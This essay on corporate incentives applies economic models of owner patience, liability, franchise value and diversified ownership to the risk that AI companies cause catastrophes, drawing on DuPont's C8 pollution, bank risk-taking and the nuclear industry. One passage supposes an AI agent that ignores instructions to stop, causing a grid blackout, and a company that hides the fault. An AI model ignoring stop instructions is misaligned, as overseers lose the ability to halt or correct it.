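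Nobody knows what chance of being caught the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19 percent. Companies rarely reported dangerous chemicals at the time. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered a limited amnesty in 1991, it received 11,000 late reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

Shapira and Zingales also list four unlikely events that led to DuPont's bill. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the neighbors' case. Frank emails survived on the company's servers. West Virginia's highest court had just started to let people exposed to a poison claim the cost of medical checks. And the neighbors' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which established the link to disease. If each event had an independent 50 percent chance, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time.

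That calculation probably understates DuPont's risk. Almost any event looks improbable after someone lists every step that led to it, and another lawyer or victim might have exposed the pollution by a different route. An employee of 3M, which supplied the C8, took concerns to the regulator. 3M then announced that it would stop making the chemical, which is how the neighbors' lawyer learned about it.

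The executives may also have misjudged the danger. A memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low levels of C8 did not threaten health. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out key findings and that people inside DuPont called C8 the company's "number one legal issue." Their article dates that remark to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, so it is weak evidence of what the executives thought in 1984.

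### Would more patience have changed the decision?

Anyone could earn 9.8 percent on Treasury bills, so using that rate does not make DuPont's owners impatient. But a more patient owner would have given the later payments more weight. An owner who discounted only for the 4.2 percent inflation expected in 1984 would have counted the penalties as about $372 million. The incinerator's cost would also rise, to about $30 million, because this owner would give full weight to each year of running it until 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8.

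This owner would buy the incinerator if the chance of having to pay were above 8 percent. An owner who discounted at 9.8 percent would need a chance of about 16 percent, again assuming the incinerator runs only until 2013. Patience would therefore have changed the decision of an executive who put the chance at 10 percent. At 6 percent, even a perfectly patient owner would have refused to spend $30 million to prevent a far larger harm.

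Earlier penalties would have given DuPont at least as much reason to build the incinerator as greater patience would have. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid ten years sooner, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and a more than 7.4 percent chance of having to pay them would have justified the incinerator.

DuPont worked to delay paying for the harm from C8. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the chemical, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." In 1994 executives received numbered copies of a memo about C8's effects and had to return them for shredding. A team that DuPont appointed jointly with the local regulator raised the acceptable level of C8 from 1 part per billion to 150. Such tactics make a company less likely to have to pay, and delay the payment if it does. A patient company has more to gain from them than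 an impatient one because it gives more weight to distant payments.

Most of the people in charge in 1984 had gone by the time of the first large settlement. Of the 29 directors that year, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the press began to cover C8 seriously, and the coverage did not connect the other ten with the chemical. Even if bonuses from 1984 had been deferred for seven years, the longest period required of British banks, the deferral would have ended 14 years before the settlement.

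### Oil drillers with little to lose

DuPont was rich enough to pay for the harm that Shapira and Zingales counted, but many oil drillers are not rich enough to pay for the harm they cause. A driller is supposed to plug a well that has run dry to keep it from polluting the land and water around it. A driller with few assets can go bankrupt instead and leave the public responsible for the well.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage they could not cover from their own assets. Insurers based each premium on the driller's ability to pay and its safety record, as the American Economic Association explains in its summary of the research. A careless driller with no money could no longer operate as cheaply as a careful one.

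Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the Texas law to compare small drillers with large ones. Small drillers' environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less oil and gas. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production that small drillers gave up. The rest, which stopped, came from expensive wells that may have cost society more than they were worth.

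The Texas law turned a distant loss into a premium due immediately, which even a short-sighted driller would notice. It did not make anyone more patient, so the improvement shows that making owners face the cost can work without patience. It cannot show whether the small drillers had also been short-sighted.

Companies can also avoid the cost by selling the well. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracked sales of American oil and gas wells. Low-earning wells were sold especially often and tended to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produced similar amounts after the sale, but the new owners were less likely to plug them.

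Patience can make such a sale more attractive. Suppose that plugging a well will cost $100,000 in 20 years. An owner who discounts at 15 percent values that cost at about $6,000 today, while one who discounts at 3 percent values it at about $55,000. The patient owner would give up much more to pass the well to a company that will probably go bankrupt before plugging it.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

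A large company can limit its potential losses from a dangerous business by putting it in a subsidiary, because limited liability protects a parent company like any other shareholder.

American law partly overrode this protection for toxic waste. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the owners and operators of a contaminated site must pay to clean it up, which can ruin them. The EPA asked for billions of dollars each from Asarco and the chemical companies Lyondell and Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of what it sought.

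If a subsidiary could not pay, its parent might have to, depending on where the plant was. In seven of the eleven federal court regions, judges could treat a parent as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or, in three of those regions, if it merely had the power to. In the other four, judges generally made a parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that parents were liable only if they had abused the corporate form or had run the polluting plant themselves.

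Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment, comparing plants in the seven regions where parents gained protection with plants in the other four, before and after. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They measured pollution released into the ground, the main target of Superfund cleanups.

The study's main comparisons also included plants that had the same parent in the same year. This makes the study especially useful for judging the effect of patience. If one company owned a plant in each kind of region, both plants had the same owners with the same horizon, so a difference between the plants could not come from how far ahead their owners looked.

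In regions where parent companies gained protection, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent over the next five years compared with other regions. For plants with publicly traded parents, the rise was about 17 percent. Plants did not produce more, but they cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15 to 17 percent. Emissions of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as emissions of other chemicals. Pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, so it is unlikely that something else in those regions caused the increase.

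Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the Supreme Court hearing in March 1998, shares in parent companies with relatively many plants in the affected regions outperformed those of other parents by about one percentage point. Returns did not differ around the ruling itself, which Akey and Appel think investors had already predicted.

The increase in pollution was modest because the ruling removed only one of several reasons for parents to limit pollution. Other laws still controlled waste at working plants, and a solvent subsidiary still had to pay for its own cleanup. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model of judgment-proof injurers would predict. It was larger when the parent was close to financial distress. Akey and Appel suggest that such parents may have put their immediate need for cash ahead of future liabilities, so short horizons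 may have made some companies react more strongly to the ruling.

Akey and Appel also cite a 1990 paper by Ringleb and Wiggins, who argued that the threat of very large liabilities encourages companies to split off dangerous stages of production into small companies. Splitting them off is most useful for slow-acting hazards, because the small company may no longer exist when people fall ill.

The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports on newer research by Lee and Bansal, who examined 7,400 American businesses owned by the 67 largest chemical groups. But companies also use subsidiaries for taxes, acquisitions and financing, so putting a dirty plant in one does not prove that the owners wanted to escape liability. DuPont moved the unit that had handled C8 into a new company, Chemours, shortly before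 losing the first of its C8 trials. The judge made clear that the move would not necessarily protect DuPont from paying, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were the main reason for it.

### Do private owners and long-term investors pollute less?

The best evidence for patient owners comes from private companies. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, matched American companies' accounts to EPA records of their greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. They separated private companies owned by private equity funds, which usually plan to sell within a few years, from independent private companies.

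Shive and Forster found that independent private companies emitted about 33 percent less greenhouse gas than public companies of similar size in the same industry and state. Among the largest emitters, the gap was 72 percent. The independent companies also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions, although this result was weaker when Shive and Forster paired each private company with a similar public one. Companies owned by private equity funds emitted about as much as public companies.

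One would expect this pattern if long horizons led to cleaner companies. A family or cooperative may plan to keep a business for decades and does not have to please investors every quarter. A private equity fund also keeps its companies off the stock market, but it wants a high price when it sells them.

However, the finding depends heavily on the comparison. Before Shive and Forster adjusted for industry and other differences, independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than public ones. Only about one in 12 companies with emissions data was independent and private. Among electric utilities, where Shive and Forster could measure output directly, independent private companies emitted roughly a fifth less than public ones for the same amount of electricity. About half of that gap disappeared when they adjusted for the age of the generators. The private companies had newer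 generators, perhaps because they cared more about emissions or for unrelated reasons.

Patient owners would also have had little financial reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions, unless cutting them saved fuel or strict rules seemed likely later. Shive and Forster chose these emissions because the polluter bears very little of the harm, and the United States had no national carbon tax during these years. Roe makes a similar argument about pollution generally.

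Shive and Forster therefore looked for other explanations among public companies, which publish more about how they are run. Companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to quarterly results had higher emissions, but this link vanished once Shive and Forster controlled for other features of the companies. Protecting managers from impatient shareholders did not help much either. Companies where shareholders cannot replace all the directors at once emitted no less than others. Companies that promise a dismissed chief executive a large payment seemed to emit more, although one sentence in the paper gives the opposite result.

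The owners' values may explain more. Shive and Forster test Hart and Zingales's idea that a company with many small shareholders drifts away from decent behavior because none of them feels responsible. An independent owner who lives near the plant may feel more responsible. Some of the private companies in the data are cooperatives, whose customers own them and may care about more than profit. But concentrated power was not enough on its own, since companies controlled by private equity funds were no cleaner than public ones, and having the chief executive also chair the board made no difference.

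Theory does not settle the matter either. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* makes the opposite prediction, that small shareholders will want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution than large shareholders will, because a small shareholder loses less profit from the spending and enjoys the same cleaner air.

Long-term investors seem to prefer more responsible companies, according to a 2017 study by Starks and others that Shive and Forster cite. Shive and Forster also found that emissions were about 10 percent lower when mutual funds owned ten percentage points more of a company, but they cannot tell whether the funds pressed companies to change or chose ones that were already clean.

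Both findings can be true. The parent-company study shows that the same owners allow more pollution when they stand to lose less. The private-company study suggests that some owners care about more than money, because they restrain themselves even when they have little to lose. It is much weaker evidence that patience alone makes selfish owners careful.

### Slow pollution and sudden disasters

The DuPont case applies most directly to AI harms that build up slowly and are hard to trace, such as damage to users' mental health. An AI developer would usually know more about its product than users or the regulator, as DuPont did about C8. If its tests could later help people sue, it would have a reason not to run them. *Production and Externalities* (2026) gives opioids as another example of a product that can cost society much more than its makers have to pay. Drug companies may market them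 aggressively despite the harm from addiction and overdoses.

Survivors of a sudden AI catastrophe would notice it immediately. Most of the delay that shrank DuPont's bill would disappear, along with most of the benefit of patience, but the limit on what the company could pay would remain. The Texas law worked partly because larger drillers with better records could replace the small ones. No AI company could pay for a $10 trillion disaster, so moving the work to a richer company would reduce the problem without solving it.

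Pollution also leaves a record. DuPont could measure C8 in the water every year and revise its decisions, and Akey and Appel could compare thousands of plants. Insurers in Texas could check whether a driller had operated safely before. But insurers have no past cases from which to set a premium for a catastrophe that has never happened, which is a problem for any plan to make AI companies buy insurance. Two AI companies could also have equally clean records even if one were ten times as likely as the other to cause a disaster.

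The size of the effect in the pollution studies is a poor guide to AI, because a rise of 5 to 9 percent is an average across many plants that pollute every year, while an AI company might make one decision that creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. DuPont's executives rejected the incinerator even though they had laboratory results showing C8 in their neighbors' tap water, and AI executives would have to give up profit over a danger that nobody can measure.

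## Can patience still make a catastrophe less likely?

An accident can ruin a company even if nobody sues. Customers may leave, or a government may shut the company down, and the owners then lose all its future profits. Patient owners value those profits more than impatient owners do, so they have more to lose from an accident that ends the business.

A firm's franchise value is the present value of the future profits it would lose if a government closed it or its customers abandoned it. If Anthropic's owners became more patient, the same profits would be worth more to them, so they would have more to lose. The earlier calculations left this effect out because they capped the owners' possible loss at $1.5 trillion, the valuation investors paid at their present discount rates.

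Suppose a young AI company expects to break even for ten years and then earn $100 billion a year from year 11 onward. If its owners discount at a yearly rate r, its franchise value in billions of dollars is

(100 / r) / (1 + r)^10

This comes to about $165 billion at 15 percent and $2.5 trillion at 3 percent, so patient owners have 15 times as much to lose.

The earlier formula for care shows how much difference patience could make. Suppose an accident would come soon, end the business and cause $10 trillion of harm. The impatient owners would spend $0.5 billion on care and leave a 0.6 percent chance of the accident. The patient owners would spend $3.2 billion and leave a 0.04 percent chance. Someone who counted the whole harm would spend $4.6 billion and leave a 0.01 percent chance. In this example, patience closes most of the gap, even if no court ever makes the company pay for the harm.

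### Why a valuable bank plays safe

Economists developed this idea to explain why some banks gamble with their depositors' money. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, describe a bank that can either make safe loans or gamble. If the gamble fails, the depositors or their insurer bear the loss and a regulator closes the bank. The bank makes safe loans as long as

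extra profit from gambling < (1 − θ) × δ × V

where θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, δ is the yearly discount factor and V is the value of all the profits a safe bank would make.

Suppose safe loans earn a bank $10 million a year. A gamble would add $20 million to this year's expected profit but carry a 20 percent chance of closure. If the owners have a discount factor of 0.95, V, the present value of the safe profits, is $200 million. They would lose an expected $38 million in future profits by gambling, so they refuse. If their factor is 0.80, V is $50 million, the expected loss is $8 million, and they gamble.

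Competition can undo the effect of patience. Banks that compete for deposits pay higher interest and earn less. If competition cut the safe profit to $2 million a year, even the patient owners would expect to lose only $7.6 million by gambling, which is too little to deter them. Hellmann and colleagues show that regulators can also accidentally encourage very patient owners to gamble by making them put more of their own money into the bank, because that money is expensive and its cost reduces future profits.

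The American evidence broadly fits the model. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition had lowered banks' franchise value and led them to take more risk. According to Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, franchise value fell from the 1950s to the 1970s, and Keeley argued that this led to more risk-taking in the 1980s, when an average of almost 100 American banks failed each year. Savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, also lost much of their franchise value. Many then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property, and taxpayers eventually had to rescue the fund that insured those deposits.

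Demsetz and colleagues also followed more than 100 American banking groups from 1986 to 1994. They estimated franchise value by comparing the market value of each group's assets with their value in its accounts, and measured risk by how much its share price moved. A group with a franchise value of 5 percent of its assets was about 18 percent less risky than a similar group with none. Groups with higher franchise value relied more on their owners' money and spread their loans more widely, but did not make fewer risky loans.

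Studies from elsewhere suggest that competition and regulation affect risk in less straightforward ways. González's *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives* compared 251 banks in 36 countries and found that strict regulation lowered franchise value, which gave banks more reason to take risks. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which thinner profits can make banks more careful by bringing them closer to failure, although competition still makes the banking system less stable overall.

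These studies compare banks with better and worse prospects, and they are good evidence that owners take less risk when they have more to lose. None measures how patient the owners were. The theory implies that patience has the same effect, since it also raises V. Owners must also see the danger coming, and the chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman apparently did not.

### Would an AI company lose its future?

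In the bank model, a regulator closes every bank whose gamble fails, but an AI company might survive its accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse, and that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as vital. Help could come as cheap loans or government contracts, and owners who expected help would count only part of their franchise value as at risk. But a disaster could also turn the public and regulators against the industry, which would make a rescue less likely.

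Owners also keep their future profits if nobody traces the harm to them, so a large franchise value gives a patient company another reason to hide it, as DuPont did.

A company can also fail without an accident, by running out of money. Trout describes research by Evans and Gilpatric on firms that face both dangers. Spending on safety makes a ruinous accident less likely, but it also lowers profit, which makes ordinary business failure more likely. A firm that mainly fears an accident may take more care than is best for everyone. A firm that mainly fears poor profits may take even less care than Shavell's model of judgment-proof injurers predicts.

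Trout thinks AI start-ups are mostly in the second position, because they lose money quickly and need to keep growing to hold on to their investors. Even owners who value the future highly may see slow growth as the main threat to it. Anthropic now has far more cash than it did in 2025, so a slow year would threaten it much less.

### Do everyday precautions prevent catastrophes?

Owners already lose money from many small failures because unhappy customers leave. If the precautions they buy for this reason also prevent disasters, the public gets some protection that the owners didn't intend.

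*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday harms. One company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier and the agencies can each pay for more safety training.

Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each hopes to win business from the others. The supplier also has a reason to spend, even if nobody blames it for accidents, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it may spend too little, since its fees capture only part of what the agencies gain. Tsoy limits the analysis to "lower-impact errors" and excludes catastrophic risks. The analysis also has no discounting, so it cannot show what patience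 would add.

Patience should add something, because a patient company will pay for repairs that take years to win back their cost. The question is how much of this protection carries over to disasters. Suppose a company spends x on everyday safety, and this changes the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to

1% × e^(−k × x/$1 billion)

where k measures how well the protection carries over. If the company spends $4 billion and k is 1, the chance falls to about 0.02 percent. If k is 0.25, it falls only to 0.37 percent, and if k is zero, it does not change. If k is −0.1, everyday safety work makes things worse, and the chance rises to about 1.5 percent.

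For k to be well above zero, the same fault must cause both small and large failures, and the company must fix that underlying fault. An AI agent that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop might ruin a spreadsheet in an office or cause a blackout in a power grid's control room. If the company finds out why the agent ignores the instruction and corrects it, both customers are safer. Trout similarly argues that measures against catastrophes that leave survivors should also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

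The control room is not protected if the company only hides the fault, for example by adding a program that restores the spreadsheet before the customer notices. The agent would still ignore instructions in the control room. Without complaints to warn it, the company might also trust the agent with more dangerous work, which is how k can become negative. Courts could give companies a better reason to repair the fault by awarding extra damages for near misses.

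Greater reliability can also increase the danger. Trout suggests that AI errors have stayed small partly because customers will not trust an unreliable system with high-stakes work. If a repair made failure half as likely in each dangerous task, but customers then gave the system three times as many of them, the total risk would rise by half. Some disasters can also happen without a malfunction, since a criminal who uses AI to plan an attack benefits from a model that follows instructions reliably.

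Some evidence suggests that everyday safety work is not enough. Trout cites a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions, nearly the same share wanted it to have higher priority, but fewer chose "much more." Trout takes this as a sign that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because respondents compared types of research and did not examine companies' budgets.

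### When one accident hurts every company

A company can also suffer for a competitor's accident. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, which became less profitable and grew more slowly. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong.

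Trout writes that after Three Mile Island, American nuclear plant owners realized they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and shares good practice. It relies mainly on embarrassing bad operators in front of their peers. The owners' mutual insurer, which is controlled by its policyholders, accepts only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums.

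The government's role also mattered. The federal regulator could revoke a plant's license, and the institute once forced out a company's top executives by passing damaging information to the regulator. Trout reports the argument that such a system lasts only while companies fear stricter regulation.

An AI industry with a similar system could take far more of a disaster's cost into account. Suppose five companies are each worth $1.5 trillion and an accident at any one would put all five out of business. The careless company would lose $1.5 trillion, but the five together would lose $7.5 trillion, or 75 percent of a $10 trillion harm. In the earlier example, a company acting alone would spend $2.7 billion on care. If the five could make one another act in their common interest, each would spend $4.3 billion, close to the best level of $4.6 billion.

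Each company would still gain by letting the others pay for safety, and the AI industry has no equivalent of the nuclear institute. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers formed, might be a start but has a very long way to go. Competitors may not trust one another, and competition law may limit what they can agree to.

A 1975 law already made every nuclear operator share the cost of a major accident, to be collected afterward. Even so, operators built an effective system to police one another only after Three Mile Island had shown them what an accident could cost. If an industry waits for its first catastrophe before cooperating, it would be too late to protect the victims of that catastrophe.

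Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down together, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. The paper models when two selfish firms would do this. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

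Fudenberg and Koh find that lower discount rates make it easier for the firms to keep to a safe pace, which supports the case for patience. But if the danger is low, the firms race. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if the firms race and 5 percent if they keep pace with safety research. If the danger stays the same however far ahead of safety research they get, both firms earn more by racing unless the yearly chance of disaster exceeds about 5 percent. That threshold doesn't depend on how patient the firms are or how many people a disaster would kill. Restraint is even harder if the firms can hide their progress, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

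### A larger prize for winning

Patience also makes winning the race more valuable. The $100 billion a year that a company fears losing may be a prize it has yet to win, and its owners will value that prize at $165 billion if they discount at 15 percent and $2.5 trillion at 3 percent.

Suppose two AI companies each expect to earn $50 billion a year for the next ten years. From year 11 onward, the leader is certain to earn $100 billion a year, and the contender has a 40 percent chance of earning the same. Each can rush the release of a new model, at some risk of an immediate disaster that would end the company. Rushing adds $20 billion to the leader's profit this year and raises the contender's chance of those later earnings to 50 percent. The table shows the largest chance of disaster that each company's owners would accept.

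| Company | Owners discounting at 15% | Owners discounting at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, already sure of its future | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Contender, still competing for it | 4.9% | 15% |

Impatient owners of either company would accept about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Patient owners of the leader would accept much less, because they would be risking a distant fortune for a quick profit. Patient owners of the contender would accept about three times as much risk as impatient ones, because hurrying helps them win the distant fortune.

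For the contender, the largest acceptable chance of disaster is

ΔV / (F + pV)

where V is the value of winning, Δ is how much hurrying raises the chance of winning, p is the chance of winning after hurrying, and F is the value of the existing business. The result rises with V and falls with F. In the example, patience makes V 15 times as large but F only 1.7 times as large, since the profits in F arrive sooner. The larger prize outweighs the larger loss whenever patience raises V by a greater proportion than F. If the profits in V and F were equally far away, patience would make no difference.

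Real AI companies probably resemble the contender more than the leader. Anthropic's high share price, for example, depends mostly on business it has not yet won. Fear of death might stop its executives from accepting a 15 percent chance of a disaster, but the owners' financial calculation would not.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the future profits of all three. In the main scenario, the companies take 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the computing power each could use to make AI more capable, they would take 69 months and face a chance of about 4 percent.

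The companies in Gan's model discount at only about 3 percent a year, and they still race. At their racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of each month's risk, by 0.083. Discounting and indifference to other companies' losses would together explain refusing a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by 0.0075 or less. In the model, the rest of the reason to hurry comes from competition for customers and profits.

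The 75 percent comes from another group's illustrative scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the speed that scenario assumes. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with more than 90 percent in the main scenario.

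A larger prize also gives companies more room to neglect safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warns that rivals may keep cutting spending on responsible development until winning is barely worthwhile. If patient owners think the prize is worth 15 times as much, the companies can cut much further before they reach that point.

### How large a harm can patience cover?

For a company that is already sure of its future, the size of the harm matters most. The table compares the franchise value from the first example, $165 billion or $2.5 trillion, with the three harms used earlier, assuming that the accident would come soon and end the business.

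| Harm to the public | Owners' loss as a share of the harm, at 15% | Owners' loss as a share of the harm, at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 165% | 2,500% |
| $10 trillion | 1.6% | 25% |
| $82,000 trillion (everyone alive) | 0.0002% | 0.003% |

Patient owners would take more care to prevent the $100 billion accident than the harm to the public alone would justify. Patience works well for accidents of this size if people can trace them to the company and respond by ending its business. It makes a $10 trillion catastrophe much less likely, but the owners still count only a quarter of the harm. Patience does almost nothing to make them count the harm from extinction, although some of their precautions against smaller accidents may help prevent it.

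Patient owners provide much less protection against harm that the company can hide, and against attacks by people using a model that works reliably and as its makers intended. While companies are competing for the lead, more patient owners may accept a greater risk of every kind of disaster in the table.

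## Do diversified or public-spirited owners change the answer?

The owners in these calculations have their money in one AI company and care only about that money. Many real owners are different. A pension fund may hold shares in thousands of companies, so a disaster at one could reduce the value of its shares in all the others. A founder may care about the people a disaster would kill.

### Owning a slice of everything

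A diversified owner is an investor who holds shares across most of the economy and so loses money when one holding harms the others. For example, a fund might own 1 percent of an oil company and 1 percent of all the farms, hotels and insurers that a warmer climate will damage. If a precaution cost the oil company $10 billion and saved the other businesses $30 billion, the fund would pay $100 million and gain $300 million.

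Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that such investors have a selfish reason to make each company count the harm it does to the rest of their portfolio. The investor comes out ahead when

b × D > a × C

where C is the cost of the precaution to the company that takes it, D is the damage it spares the investor's other companies, and a and b are the fractions of each that the investor owns.

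Condon uses the example of BlackRock, an asset manager whose funds own part of most large listed companies. If Exxon and Chevron cut their emissions by 40 percent and their share prices fell by a fifth as a result, BlackRock's funds would lose about $6.3 billion on the two oil companies, but their other holdings would avoid about $9.7 billion of climate damage. Condon thinks this explains why large investors have pressed oil producers to emit less. The funds would lose money, however, if increased emissions from other producers offset more than about 35 percent of the cut.

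Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, builds on the point that holding many companies protects an investor against trouble at one of them but not against systematic risk, which hits them all at once. An index fund, which holds the whole market, gains little when one company beats its rivals, because it owns the rivals too, but it does gain if a crash becomes less likely. Gordon's main examples of systematic risk are climate change, financial instability and social instability, and a large AI disaster would belong with them. Critics worry that investors who own competing companies will want them to compete less, at customers' expense. Gordon replies that preventing harm to the whole economy protects employees and consumers as well as shareholders.

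American company law allows directors to consider diversified investors' other holdings but does not require them to. A diversified investor sued Meta's directors for pursuing the company's profits at the expense of its shareholders' other investments, and a Delaware court rejected the claim in 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) explains that directors may take diversified investors' interests into account, and that a company could choose to require its directors to do so.

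### When every share price falls

SIFMA, a trade association for American securities firms, put the value of the world's listed companies at about $127 trillion at the end of 2024. Share prices rose strongly in 2025, so $150 trillion is a reasonable round figure. If an AI disaster killed ten million people and lowered every share price by a fifth, shareholders would lose $30 trillion. Valuing each life at $10 million adds $100 trillion, for a total of $130 trillion before counting lost wages or homes.

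An investor who owns one millionth of every company would lose $30 million in this disaster. She also pays one millionth of whatever the AI company spends on care. She therefore wants the AI company to behave as if it would lose the whole $30 trillion itself. The table applies the earlier formula for care.

| Whose losses count | Loss counted | Spending on care | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
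| Owners of the AI company alone | $1.5 trillion | $2.7 billion | 1 in 1,500 |
| Diversified owners | $30 trillion | $5.7 billion | 1 in 30,000 |
| Everyone | $130 trillion | $7.2 billion | 1 in 130,000 |

Diversified owners would make this disaster 20 times less likely than owners who hold only the AI company would, but the risk would still be more than four times as high as the public would want.

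An owner's holdings matter more here than her patience. If the disaster came ten years after the decision, a diversified owner who discounted at 15 percent would count 5.7 percent of the harm, while an owner who discounted at 3 percent but held only the AI company's shares would count less than 0.9 percent.

Diversified owners also have less reason to race. If an early release adds $50 billion to one company's profit but takes $40 billion of it from rivals, an investor who owns all the companies gains only $10 billion. If investors can buy the rivals' shares, this weakens the competition that made patient owners of one company accept more danger.

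But she also counts the benefits to her other companies. If the early release raised their value by $500 billion, she would accept a 1 percent chance of the disaster, because the shareholders' expected loss is only $300 billion, while the public's is $1.3 trillion. Some of the $500 billion might come from replacing workers with cheaper AI, in which case part of the shareholders' gain would be a loss to wage earners.

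### People outside the portfolio

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, is skeptical that diversified owners can remedy climate change, partly because index funds bear only a fraction of its social cost. A drought that ruins a family farm does not lower the value of a share index unless it also hurts a listed company.

The same gap could make diversified owners less careful about some AI disasters. Suppose criminals use an AI model to start an epidemic that kills a million people in countries with few listed companies, causing $10 trillion of harm. World share prices barely move, but the careless AI company loses its entire $1.5 trillion value. Its customers move to rivals, whose shares gain $1 trillion. An investor who owned only the careless company would count 15 percent of the harm, while diversified owners, who also own the rivals, would count only 5 percent.

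A diversified owner can also reduce her loss by waiting. American shares lost about a third of their value in early 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and regained it by August. An investor who could wait therefore lost almost nothing on her shares, far less than one who had to sell in March. Shares recovered despite the pandemic's death toll, which the World Health Organization estimates had reached about 15 million by the end of 2021.

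Extinction would wipe out the whole $150 trillion. That is about 100 times what Anthropic's owners could lose, but less than 0.2 percent of the $82,000 trillion value of everyone's lives.

Even a diversified owner who wants a company to be more careful might have no say. Tallarita notes that most companies, including most carbon emitters, are either private or controlled by a dominant owner. *Controlling Externalities* presents evidence that index funds are poorly placed to make such companies account for the harm they do to others. Anthropic is also a controlled company, and holders of the shares it sold to the public "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, according to its filing (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). How careful Anthropic is therefore depends much more on the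 people who control it than on its public shareholders.

### Owners who care about strangers

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists whose idea Shive and Forster tested on polluters, argued in 2017 that companies should maximize shareholder welfare rather than market value. Market value is what the shares would sell for, while shareholder welfare also includes whatever else shareholders care about, such as clean rivers or other people's safety.

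Milton Friedman thought a company should make money within the rules and let its shareholders do good with their own share of it. That works if shareholders can repair a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. But if a company saves $1 million by polluting a river that would cost $10 million to clean, shareholders who care about the river would rather give up the $1 million. Catastrophes that kill people are an extreme case because money can't undo the deaths.

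An owner's concern for others can go into the earlier calculation. Let λ be the weight she gives to a dollar of harm to strangers, compared with a dollar of her own. If she can decide for the company, she approves an early release when

θ × (G − d × q × W) > λ × d × q × H

Here θ is the fraction of the company she owns and G is its extra profit. As before, q is the added chance of disaster, d the discount factor, W what the company can lose and H the harm to others.

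The table shows the choice of someone who owns 0.1 percent of the company in the earlier example of an early release. The release still carries a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster in ten years, but the $50 billion arrives immediately.

| Weight on a stranger's dollar | Owner discounting at 15% | Owner discounting at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Releases | Releases |
| One thousandth of her own | Releases | Holds back |
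| One hundredth of her own | Holds back | Holds back |

If an owner cares nothing for strangers, no amount of patience changes her decision. If she cares a little, patience can change it, because it gives more weight to deaths ten years away. If she cares somewhat more, she holds back even when impatient.

A very small weight is enough because she pays only a thousandth of the cost, like the executive who feared for her own life. Someone who owned the entire company and discounted at 3 percent would hold back only if she valued a stranger's dollar more than half as much as her own.

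The formula assumes that she cares ten times as much about ten million deaths as about one million, but her concern may not grow that fast.

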